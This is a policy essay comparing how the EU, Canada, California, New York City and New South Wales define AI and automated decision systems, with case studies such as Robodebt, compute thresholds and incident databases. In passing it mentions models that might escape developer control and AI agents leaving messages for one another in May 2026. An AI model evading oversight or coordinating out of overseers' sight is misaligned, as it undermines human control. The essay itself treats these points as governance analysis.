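The disputed paragraph of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Bello y Villarino and colleagues think the Commission is targeting systems that go beyond traditional techniques like regression, particularly "black box" systems whose results are difficult to explain. On that reading, a fraud score that uses plain regression may not be AI. On a narrower reading, the paragraph excludes only software that makes other calculations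 run faster. This fits the Commission's examples better, which concern weather simulations and satellite bandwidth. It also fits the Act, which treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and would do much less to regulate it if ordinary regressions did not count as AI. Still, an agency that wanted to avoid the Act could point out that the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is basic.

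Another exclusion covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they use machine learning. The Commission means trivial predictors, such as a program that always forecasts the average. Read literally, though, the exclusion could exempt an elaborate model because it performs badly. A vendor could sell a model for choosing which families to investigate, discover that it predicts no better than a simple average, and argue that it was never AI. A court would probably reject the argument, because a useless model can do more damage to the people it scores than a good one.

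A method's age is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In 2020 British authorities cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, notes that the algorithm used decades-old statistical methods but raised the same bias problems that people associate with complex models, and that senior civil servants resigned over it.

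Drafters can define AI by comparing software with people instead of listing techniques. The state government of New South Wales, for example, describes AI as the ability to perform tasks that would normally require human intelligence. O'Shaughnessy finds that such definitions give less legal certainty than technical ones but cope better with new technology. The OECD's 2019 technical definition, for instance, mentioned predictions, recommendations and decisions but not "content", so it arguably left out software that generates text and images.

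### Definitions by function: Canada and California

Canada's federal government can regulate automated decisions without settling what AI is. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines AI as technology for tasks that would ordinarily take "biological brainpower", but its duties apply to automated decision systems, which it defines as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The latter definition explicitly includes rules-based systems and regression. According to Bello y Villarino and colleagues, governments generally use the presence of AI as a proxy for risk, and the directive is the standout exception.

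The word "judgment" keeps the directive from covering every program in government. According to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope, software falls outside the directive if it only automates a calculation or applies a clear criterion from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. This test works well when a statute supplies the formula, but is less reliable when officials devise one themselves and believe, or claim, that the statute allows it. Robodebt's managers could have described income averaging as a calculation. The better reading is that the software replaced an officer's inquiry into what someone had earned, so the directive's definition would fit. But an agency usually classifies its own systems first, and Robodebt's agency had misread the law on which that classification would have depended.

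A rule with a broad definition can also have narrow coverage. Canada's directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, and it applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department has since modified them significantly.

California's main rules on automated decisions apply to businesses. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), announced the final version in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules define automated decisionmaking technology as technology that processes personal information and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace" it, as quoted in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Businesses that use such technology for a significant decision have duties that include notifying people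 beforehand and letting them opt out in some circumstances.

The CPPA narrowed this definition in stages. An early draft for its board covered computation that served as the "whole or part of a system" to make a decision or help a person make one. According to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*, a later version required the technology to "substantially facilitate" the decision, which meant being a key factor in it. The final version requires the technology to wholly or substantially replace the human decision.

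CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises public comments on a late draft of the rules and gives the agency's replies. Some commenters still thought the rules reached too far. They said the definition could cover ordinary tools that companies had used for decades, including software for tracking safety or working out who qualified for a routine bonus. Some wanted to limit the definition to machine learning that makes final decisions. Others thought the last change had made the rules ineffective, because a business could avoid them by adding a minimal human step.

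The agency also deleted its definition of AI. One commenter feared that companies would then claim their algorithms were "actually AI and therefore exempt", whereas in Europe the incentive is to claim that a system is not AI. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decision-making, whether or not it uses AI.

California now has a separate definition for the workplace. A law signed on 30 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, covers computation that is "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affects people. The word "assist" makes this definition broader than the one in the privacy rules, but the process must also derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and the law excludes calculators and databases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's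 *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, called automated decision systems "typically predictive" AI. Whether a system made only of written rules counts may therefore depend on how broadly a court reads "data analytics".

### How a human reviewer can take a system out of scope

Many rules on automated decisions apply only if a person plays little or no part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. An organisation that has an employee approve each result can claim that its decisions are not solely automated. But European data protection authorities said in joint guidance in 2018 that organisations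 cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice closed part of the gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline, but argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, the duty to explain the score under Article 22 would have fallen only on the lender, which would not have had the explanation. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

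This helps when a lender nearly always follows a score, but less when the lender considers the score alongside several other facts, because someone must then establish how much weight the score had. The applicant rarely knows, and the lender has little reason to disclose it.

The CPPA's final definition covers technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency rejected a business commenter's argument that California's statute had borrowed a European term of art and that the state should therefore regulate only solely automated decisions. But a business can still use the technology without the duties if a human reviewer is involved in the decision. According to Faegre Drinker, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

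This test requires more than a signature. The assessors in Arkansas would have failed it because they could not change the number of hours. A reviewer who approves a rejection every ten seconds should fail too, since the CPPA says that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time to it. However, the agency declined to add explicit time and resource requirements to the rule. Commenters had asked for them because people tend to over-rely on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias.

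The rule can also cover a hiring tool for some applicants and not for others in the same round of hiring. Suppose the tool ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications carefully before choosing whom to interview. A person made the decision about those 50, but the other 950 lost their chance because of a ranking that nobody reviewed, so for them the tool appears to have replaced the recruiter. An employer that considers only the applications the recruiter read will conclude that the rule does not apply.

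New York City provides some evidence of what happens when employers make this judgement themselves. The city's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit this to tools whose output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices. Because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, the researchers could not tell whether an employer without these documents had broken the law, had not used such tools or had decided that its tools fell outside the law.

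The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that do count as AI. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed high-risk use is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence the outcome, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so most fraud scores and applicant rankings should still be subject to those duties.

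Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers automated systems even when an officer reviews the output and makes the final decision. An earlier version referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* reported that this wording caused confusion and hid the intention to cover any system that influences the process. The revised scope includes a "related assessment" as well as the decision. For the two highest of the four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a nominal reviewer, although the reviewer it appoints may still do the job poorly.

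California's workplace law combines these approaches. Employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision. This check is weak because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. If a faulty door sensor recorded an employee as absent, a reviewer who checked the sensor's log would find the same false record. The rule on burden of proof is stricter. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output, or that it followed the rules.

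### Thresholds for frontier models

Laws on frontier models use a different kind of test, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers performed during training. A common estimate for large language models is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it processed in training. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

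The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its test results and number of users.

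California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those a developer uses to fine-tune the model later. The model in the example would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. The Act's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a model above both thresholds and still avoid those duties.

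Critics say these laws wrongly treat a model's size as a measure of its risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Developers can improve a model by training it on better data or a stronger model's answers, or by letting it work longer on each question, and a count of the computing power used in its own training may capture little of this. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

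The capabilities that a fixed computing threshold covers also change over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer that needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations for some capability today could achieve it with 10²⁵ after 16 months. Models with that capability would then start to fall below the European threshold, while many unremarkable models would rise above it as budgets grew.

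In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend these lines as a first filter because developers can estimate compute before training starts and measure it cheaply, and because it correlates with capability. They think compute should determine which models get a closer look, and capability tests and other evidence should determine what happens next. The European law partly follows this approach by allowing exceptions above and below its line. Drafters can also set a lower line for models trained on more dangerous data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting line of 10²⁶ operations but a line of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

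This defence works if the threshold is meant to find models that might help someone build a weapon or escape their developer's control, but not if anyone treats it as a general measure of danger. By the same formula, training a fraud score with 50 weights by going through a million past cases 100 times takes 6 × 50 × 100 million operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. The European threshold is more than 300 trillion times higher, so no sensible adjustment would make it cover the fraud score.

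### Six systems and four definitions

The table compares five systems that have done harm, and a large language model (LLM) that screens job applications, with the wording of four definitions. It ignores jurisdiction. For example, California's privacy law generally does not apply to government agencies, as the CPPA notes, so it would not cover a Californian Robodebt. The Californian column uses the privacy rules, and the last column uses the European and Californian compute thresholds.

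| System | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | California's privacy rules | Frontier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No: people wrote all the rules | Yes: it replaced an officer's inquiry into earnings | Yes: where debts went out without a real review | No: it involved no training |
| MiDAS | Arguable: written rules, but they combined facts into a finding of fraud | Yes: it replaced judgement about fraud | Yes: for findings without staff; arguable for the rest | No: written rules need no training run |
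| Arkansas algorithm | Arguable: written rules, but it resembles an expert system | Yes: it replaced nurses' discretion | Yes: assessors could not change the result | No: written rules need no training run |
| Dutch risk model | Yes: it learned from data | Yes: its score guided officials | Arguable: officials checked files without knowing the reasons for a score | No: far too little compute |
| Health-risk algorithm | Arguable: it learned from data, but the status of regression is unclear | Yes: its score assisted decisions about care | Arguable: the cut-off was automatic, but staff could play a part afterwards | No: far too little compute |
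| LLM that screens job applicants | Yes: it uses machine learning | Yes: Canada's guide names AI résumé screening | Arguable: it depends on what the recruiter does | Arguable: it depends on the model's training compute |

Some of these answers could change if more facts became public. If the commercial health-risk model used something more complex than regression, its European answer would be "yes". For MiDAS and Arkansas, "no" is the more likely answer in Europe, because courts will probably see both as written rules that a computer carried out. Some cells are arguable mainly because the Commission counts expert systems as AI. California's new workplace definition would give a different set of answers again. It covers software that assists a decision, so its wording would fit the Dutch model, the health score and the LLM, but its list of techniques would leave the three rules-based systems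 in doubt.

A legal definition of AI can also cover one part of a scheme but miss the part that did most of the damage. The European definition covers the Dutch model used to choose which parents to examine, but not the all-or-nothing rule that set how much they had to repay.

In the last row, the compute threshold and the other definitions concern different things. An employer could switch from a model above the threshold to a smaller one below it and still treat applicants the same way. The switch might end the developer's duties without reducing the applicant's need for a fair hearing.

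### New York's spreadsheets

Drafters who define systems by function, as Canada does, have to decide whether to include spreadsheets. New York City's council voted in late 2017 to set up a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems, which began work in 2018. The law creating it covered computerised algorithms "used to make or assist in making decisions". According to O'Shaughnessy, a city agency argued at a hearing that this definition was so broad that it might include simple calculations such as spreadsheet formulas. The members struggled to agree on the scope. By the end of its 18-month term, the task force had moved from asking how the city should handle these systems to asking which systems should be subject to oversight.

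The agency's objection to the wording had some merit. A caseworker's spreadsheet that adds up a tenant's rent arrears assists a decision, and requiring a full assessment of every such spreadsheet would waste a great deal of time. But the simplicity of a formula does not show how an agency will use the result. An official could have run Robodebt's averaging in a spreadsheet, so an exemption for simple calculations would have covered it.

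California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, tried to solve this by making the exemption conditional. Its rules normally exempt calculators and spreadsheets, but cover them if they replace a human decision. An earlier draft gave the example of a business that used a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote, according to the National Law Review. Businesses complained that the condition defeated the purpose of the exemption. The CPPA kept the condition because otherwise a company could avoid the rules by moving a significant decision into an exempt tool.

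O'Shaughnessy recommends starting with a broad scope and narrowing it only where enforcement requires it or where the rule targets a harm specific to complex algorithms. The workload under a broad definition depends on what the law requires for each system. Suppose a city has 10,000 spreadsheets and programs that might assist a decision. Full assessments taking 40 hours each would require 400,000 hours, or more than 200 years of one employee's time. A ten-minute form on how each system's use affects people would take about 1,700 hours in total, roughly one employee's year, and the city could reserve full assessments for the few dozen systems that cut benefits, raise debts or start investigations. The requirements in Canada's directive similarly rise with a system's likely impact on people.

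A short form still relies on honest answers from staff who would rather avoid the longer one. New South Wales tells officials to use its AI framework when in doubt, but Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that classifying a system as AI brings extra work and possibly outside scrutiny. A city could counter this by publishing the short forms, including those where staff concluded that no assessment was needed, so that a claimant's lawyer can challenge the classification before the system sends out a wrong bill.

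## How many risky systems are missed when rules cover only AI?

A rule limited to AI would miss more than half of the riskier systems in the New South Wales state government, according to the best available count. Bello y Villarino and colleagues judged that 29 of the 49 systems posing a potentially elevated risk were not AI under the European definition. They worked from brief descriptions and relied mostly on one person's ratings, so the true share could be quite different. Disclosure rules in California and New York City have also missed systems, but mainly because agencies and employers decided for themselves whether they had anything to report.

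### 163 systems in New South Wales

The data came from a survey for *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024), a report by Weatherall, Henman and colleagues for the state's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. They asked every state department, agency and local council to list systems that fully or partly automated decisions affecting the public, using either machine learning or traditional programming. The Ombudsman's office checked and extended the list in early 2024, bringing it to 266 named systems. Bello y Villarino and colleagues removed those that belonged to local councils and those that agencies had discontinued or were only planning, which left 163. The list contains no police systems, because the police are outside the Ombudsman's mandate.

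One researcher then rated all 163 systems on three questions: whether the system was high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whether it posed a potentially elevated risk under the New South Wales government's AI framework, and whether it was AI under the European definition. The state's framework requires a system to meet only one of six risk indicators, which include influencing an administrative decision, using sensitive information and producing results that people cannot explain. The researcher rated every system on one question before starting the next, and spread the work over several weeks, so that the risk ratings would be less likely to influence the ratings of whether a system was AI. The team counted "probably" as yes and "unlikely" as no, and set aside any system that the researcher had rated "possible" or knew too little about.

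The researcher could give a clear answer on both AI and the state's risk test for 113 systems.

| | Not AI | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potentially elevated risk | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| Potentially elevated risk | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Total | 63 | 50 | 113 |

Among the riskier systems, 41 per cent were AI (20 of 49), compared with 47 per cent of the others (30 of 64). A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so the table does not show that AI systems are safer. But in this sample, being AI did not mark a system out as risky. An inspector who examined all 50 AI systems would find 20 of the riskier ones. An inspector who drew 50 systems out of a hat would on average find

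50 × 49/113 ≈ 22.

This is surprising, because two of the six indicators (acting autonomously and being hard to explain) should apply to AI more often than to written rules.

Agencies described more than 20 of the systems in terms such as "rule-based" or "utilising business rules". One is a partly automated decision tree that prison staff use to classify inmates. Another registers a birth automatically if the parents' submission satisfies every rule. Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that the agencies may have designed and monitored all these systems with great care, but they object that the state's AI framework does not require anyone to assess them. The state's general rules for technology projects may still apply, but those mainly cover matters such as budgets and the risk that a project will fail.

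### How reliable is the 59 per cent?

A second researcher rated 34 randomly chosen systems for risk and agreed with the first on 18 of them, or 53 per cent. Random guessing among the three possible answers would produce about 33 per cent agreement. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, one rater gave a definite answer and the other could not tell, so the descriptions were often too thin to support a rating. The raters gave opposite answers on only four systems: three chatbots with narrow jobs, such as planning a visitor's itinerary, and a toll rebate scheme.

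The team did not repeat this check for the AI ratings, which matter just as much. If five of the 29 riskier non-AI systems were reclassified as AI, non-AI systems would go from a majority of the riskier systems to a minority. One candidate is Rippledown, which looks for anomalies in pathology orders and bills by applying rules in sequence. Its name matches ripple-down rules, a technique that Australian researchers developed for building medical expert systems, and the European Commission counts at least some expert systems as AI. *Analysis of Risk levels and use of AI in Automated Decision-Making systems* lists all the ratings.

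The 50 systems without a clear rating add more uncertainty. If all 50 were riskier systems that used AI, the share of riskier systems that did not use AI would fall from 59 to 29 per cent (29 of 99). If all 50 were riskier systems that did not use AI, it would rise to 80 per cent (79 of 99). Neither extreme is likely, but even at the lower figure, rules that cover only AI would miss more than a quarter of the riskier systems.

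In the study's abstract, the researcher calls the 49 systems "high-risk", which overstates what the study measured. A system needs only one indicator to be rated as having potentially elevated risk, and the rating doesn't account for safeguards. The researcher inferred risk from each system's purpose rather than from observed harm. The table also doesn't measure severity, so a tool that classifies prisoners counts the same as one that refunds motorway tolls.

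### Does AI add risks of its own?

Bello y Villarino and colleagues recommend applying risk-based rules to all automated decision systems in the public sector. Simple systems can also rely on faulty data and repeat an error quickly across thousands of cases. One of their examples is a New South Wales system that automatically took money from people's bank accounts to pay debts to the state. This led the Ombudsman to investigate whether the process was lawful.

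They add that officials may not know a product contains AI, and that a later update can introduce it without anyone noticing that the system now needs an assessment. They also argue that a rule limited to AI gives agencies a reason to keep an old rules-based system when a newer one would produce better results.

They also discuss the opposing view, that AI is itself a source of risk. AI systems can act with some autonomy, change as they learn and produce results that nobody can trace, and they can magnify familiar problems such as biased data. On this view, a sensitive use deserves extra scrutiny when the system has these properties. The table cannot be used to refute this, because it records only whether a system reached the threshold, and the 20 AI systems could be much more dangerous than the 29 others.

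This is a good argument for placing extra requirements on AI systems, such as regular tests for changes in performance, but a poor one for exempting the other 29. A prisoner put in the wrong security class needs a way to correct the mistake, whether a decision tree or a machine-learning model made it.

### California's empty register

California's experience suggests that a wider definition achieves little if nobody checks who reports. A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to compile an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The law covers software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI if it assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The department's first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), received replies from 198 of 204 agencies,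 none of which reported a high-risk system.

California has more than four times as many people as New South Wales, where the researchers studied 163 state systems and rated at least 49 as potentially of elevated risk. Agencies in New South Wales listed every system that helped to make decisions about the public, and researchers judged the risk afterwards. Californian agencies had to judge for themselves whether a system was high-risk, and if they decided it was not, nobody else had a record of it to examine.

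California's answer was wrong. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state's prison system had used the risk assessment tool COMPAS for at least a decade. The unemployment agency had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. A narrow definition of AI does not excuse omitting COMPAS, because COMPAS is a statistical tool and the law covers statistical modelling. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who study technology and privacy at American universities, asked the department for the data behind the inventory. In their CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they say they received a single spreadsheet with "no" against each agency.

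The second inventory, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026 and lists eight systems from four agencies. Six are in use:

- COMPAS, which helps prison staff plan a person's rehabilitation
- a score that predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release
- a tool that recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end a person's parole
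- two products that look for cheating by students at California State University
- a fraud detector for unemployment claims

The other two are an unfinished tool for checking whether cannabis packaging appeals to children and an abandoned trial of a generative AI model for screening job applications.

Some entries contain information that the people affected could use. A prisoner with the highest reoffending score cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. The corrections department cannot change a score the software has calculated, so anyone who wants to appeal must write to the county that reported the criminal record. In the entry for its detector of AI-written essays, the university acknowledges that outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers.

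According to KPBS, the department says the list is longer because it evaluated the agencies' answers more thoroughly, including by meeting with them. But it interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so the interviews were unlikely to uncover systems at agencies that had answered "no". Copeland and Glaberson say that at least two known systems are still missing. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts risk among patients of Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance for people on low incomes. They also point out that the law has no penalty for an agency that fails to report.

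KPBS notes that the inventory leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant that helps state employees draft documents and research policy. This omission, unlike some others, is reasonable as long as nobody uses Poppy to help decide a person's case.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 carries fines but has produced few disclosures. It requires independent, annual, public bias audits, yet only 18 of the 391 employers that Wright and colleagues checked had published one. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit that employers had made public between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024, and found 116.

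These figures don't show the compliance rate, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law, 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance, but if 200 did, the rate would be 9 per cent. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, one reason for an employer to decide that it is not covered is that publishing an audit can invite lawsuits.

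The city gave employers little reason to worry about being wrong. The New York State Comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also misrouted 75 per cent of the calls that the Comptroller's staff made to test its complaints system, so a worker's complaint might never have reached the agency responsible.

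The city agency committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It got new leadership in January 2026, but Gibson Dunn's client note *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes first enforcement initiatives that concerned consumer fees and subscription traps. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders further research on how algorithmic tools affect employees. That research may improve a future law, but it will not make employers comply with Local Law 144.

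### What wider rules would cost

Rules for all automated decisions would create more paperwork, and the New South Wales table gives a rough idea of how much. If the state screened only AI, officials would look at 50 systems to find 20 riskier ones, or 2.5 systems for each one found. Screening the other 63 would find another 29, or 2.2 for each, so the additional screening would be at least as productive. It would also include 34 systems without elevated risk, but these would need only a short form.

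Full assessments would add more work, because their number would rise from 20 to 49. If each took 40 hours, the extra 29 would take 1,160 hours, which is less than a year's work for one employee, and the state could easily manage that. But the survey included only systems that help make decisions about the public, and a law covering every office spreadsheet would bring in far more harmless software.

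Some of this work adds no burden. The NSW Ombudsman's *Automated decision making systems* reminds agencies that their decisions must comply with administrative law "whatever technology is used". An agency that does not know whether its software follows the law already has a problem, and a form is an easy way to discover it.

Asking whether a system materially affects a person is a good way to exclude harmless software. In California's second inventory, six agencies withdrew seven systems they had first reported as high-risk, mostly arguing that the systems did not materially affect anyone. The withdrawn systems included two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity monitor and software for analysing legislative bills. The public loses little if an inventory of decisions about people omits these.

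One withdrawal is less reassuring. The Department of Health Care Access and Information said that its funding portal did not materially affect anyone, and that it used no machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI "in determining eligibility". If the portal applies written rules to decide who can receive funding, those rules could matter a great deal to applicants, but the law would still leave them out because they are not on its list of techniques. Selecting systems by their effect on people works properly only if the law does not also exclude some because of the technique they use.

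Officials can also disagree about what counts as an effect. The two Australian raters differed over an online wills system that picks out documents for a senior official to examine. One thought that it influenced an administrative decision, while the other was unsure because the official still made the decision. Even so, tests based on a system's use appear to identify risk better than its status as AI. The EU's list of high-risk uses and the New South Wales indicators gave the same verdict on 76 of the 104 systems that the main researcher could rate on both, or 73 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 53 per cent. A system's status as AI matched the New South Wales verdict in only 48 per cent of cases, slightly below the 51 per cent expected by chance. (The same person made all these ratings, which may have made the two risk tests look more consistent than they are.)

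Copeland and Glaberson have a more basic objection to registers. They argue that a transparency law accepts that agencies may adopt these systems and then builds an expensive bureaucracy around them, which makes their use seem normal. They are right that listing a harmful system does not stop it. But a legislature that wanted to ban or restrict such systems would still need to know where agencies were using them. In 2026, California considered a stricter rule, a bill to prohibit state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system, but it died in the appropriations process in May.

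Enforcement is the harder problem, because filtering systems by their effect does not help when an agency gives the wrong answer and nobody checks. COMPAS would have met almost any sensible test of effect in 2024, and the corrections department still did not report it. Wider rules could also reduce the share of systems that get checked. An office that could examine 32 systems a year would cover 64 per cent of the 50 AI systems in the New South Wales table, but only 28 per cent of all 113 systems.

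A small office could do more by checking some of the agencies that report nothing. In the second Californian inventory, 171 of the 175 agencies that returned surveys had no high-risk systems on the list. If 17 of those 171 should have listed one, inspectors who examined the software of 20 agencies chosen at random from the 171 would have nearly a nine in ten chance of catching at least one of the 17. If wrong answers carried a penalty, the agencies that weren't inspected would also have a reason to answer carefully, since they could not know in advance which ones would be chosen.

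## How does the definition of AI safety decide which risks are studied?

A definition of AI safety affects research when an institution uses it to decide which evidence to collect or which test results require action. The narrow sense now shapes an international scientific report and most developers' safety policies. Research that fits it has grown quickly at the main AI conferences, but hardly any of those papers are mainly about catastrophic risk. Similarly, very few AI ethics papers are mainly about government systems like those that harmed people in Australia and the Netherlands.

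### The scope of the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to general-purpose AI, so it leaves out debt calculators and fraud scores, however much harm they do. They also narrowed it to risks at the frontier. A general-purpose model that ranks job applicants is still a kind of system the report covers, but whether the model discriminates is no longer one of the report's main subjects.

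In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio says the report focuses on the frontier partly because uncertainty is high there, which he thinks makes a rigorous review especially valuable. Leaving the broader effects of AI to the United Nations panel is sensible as long as governments also read the panel's work. A minister who read only this report would find eight sections on risks, from cyberattacks to effects on jobs, but none devoted to wrongful decisions about welfare benefits.

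The sections on jobs and human autonomy also make the report broader than a study of catastrophe. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller complain that international safety reports have largely neglected bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition, but it did address bias, so their complaint fits the 2026 edition better.

### What sets off a developer's precautions

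A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of these policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ideally, a framework sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, and if a model reaches that threshold, the developer must have a safeguard of a specified strength.

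Suppose a company tests whether its model helps novices with a laboratory task related to biological weapons. If the model raises their success rate by more than 20 percentage points, the company might require filters that block 99 per cent of such requests before it releases the model. A model that ranked older job applicants unfairly would pass this test, so the company would need a different rule to stop its release.

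Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro report in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) that most frameworks have no such rule for discrimination. The usual triggers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They report two exceptions. The chip company NVIDIA requires an independent ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the Canadian developer Cohere's framework covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

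A company can name a risk without firmly committing to deal with it. In a comparison of 12 companies by Stelling and colleagues, Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8 per cent, while the median was 18 per cent and the highest score was Anthropic's 34 per cent. The criteria were designed for catastrophic risk, which may have counted against a company with other priorities. Most of the companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already named. A company that leaves a type of harm off its list is therefore unlikely to discover the omission by following its own policy.

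These private lists are also gaining legal force. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company whose framework does not promise checks for discrimination does not violate it by failing to check.

### What an incident database counts

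Researchers look for patterns in the reports of harm collected in incident databases, so what they find depends on which reports a database accepts. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used statistics on recorded incidents in their risk analysis, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, infringement of rights or loss of property. Robodebt infringed people's rights and took their money, so it meets this definition if its calculator was AI. The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026 clearly involved AI, but they would not have met the definition until they led to harm.

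Other collections have looser rules. The AI Incident Database, a public website, accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is implicated, and its editors have included Robodebt. The AIAAIC Repository also covers incidents involving algorithms and automation, so a system doesn't have to count as AI to be included. Two careful researchers using different collections could therefore get very different incident totals for the same year.

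Even with agreed rules, the number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm. Suppose a database has 100 entries. One is Robodebt, which affected 433,000 people, and the other 99 are scams using AI-generated voices that affected 1,000 people each. Automated decisions would account for 1 per cent of the incidents but 81 per cent of the people affected. Databases also include only incidents that someone notices, and a company is more likely to notice an attack on its servers than a rejected job applicant is to notice a faulty automated decision.

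### What 69,290 conference papers are about

Silva and Oduro examined how AI safety research treats harm to Black people. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought takes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, to represent all humanity. They reasoned that if AI safety had inherited this habit, its researchers would treat some people's suffering as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. They made three predictions from this argument and stated which results would contradict them.

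The predictions were tested on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four machine learning conferences supplied 76.5 per cent of the papers, three language technology conferences supplied 21.1 per cent, and three conferences on ethics and society supplied 2.5 per cent.

A DeepSeek language model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety in the narrow sense, ethics, the reliability and explanation of narrower models, and everything else. It was instructed to put unclear cases in safety or ethics.

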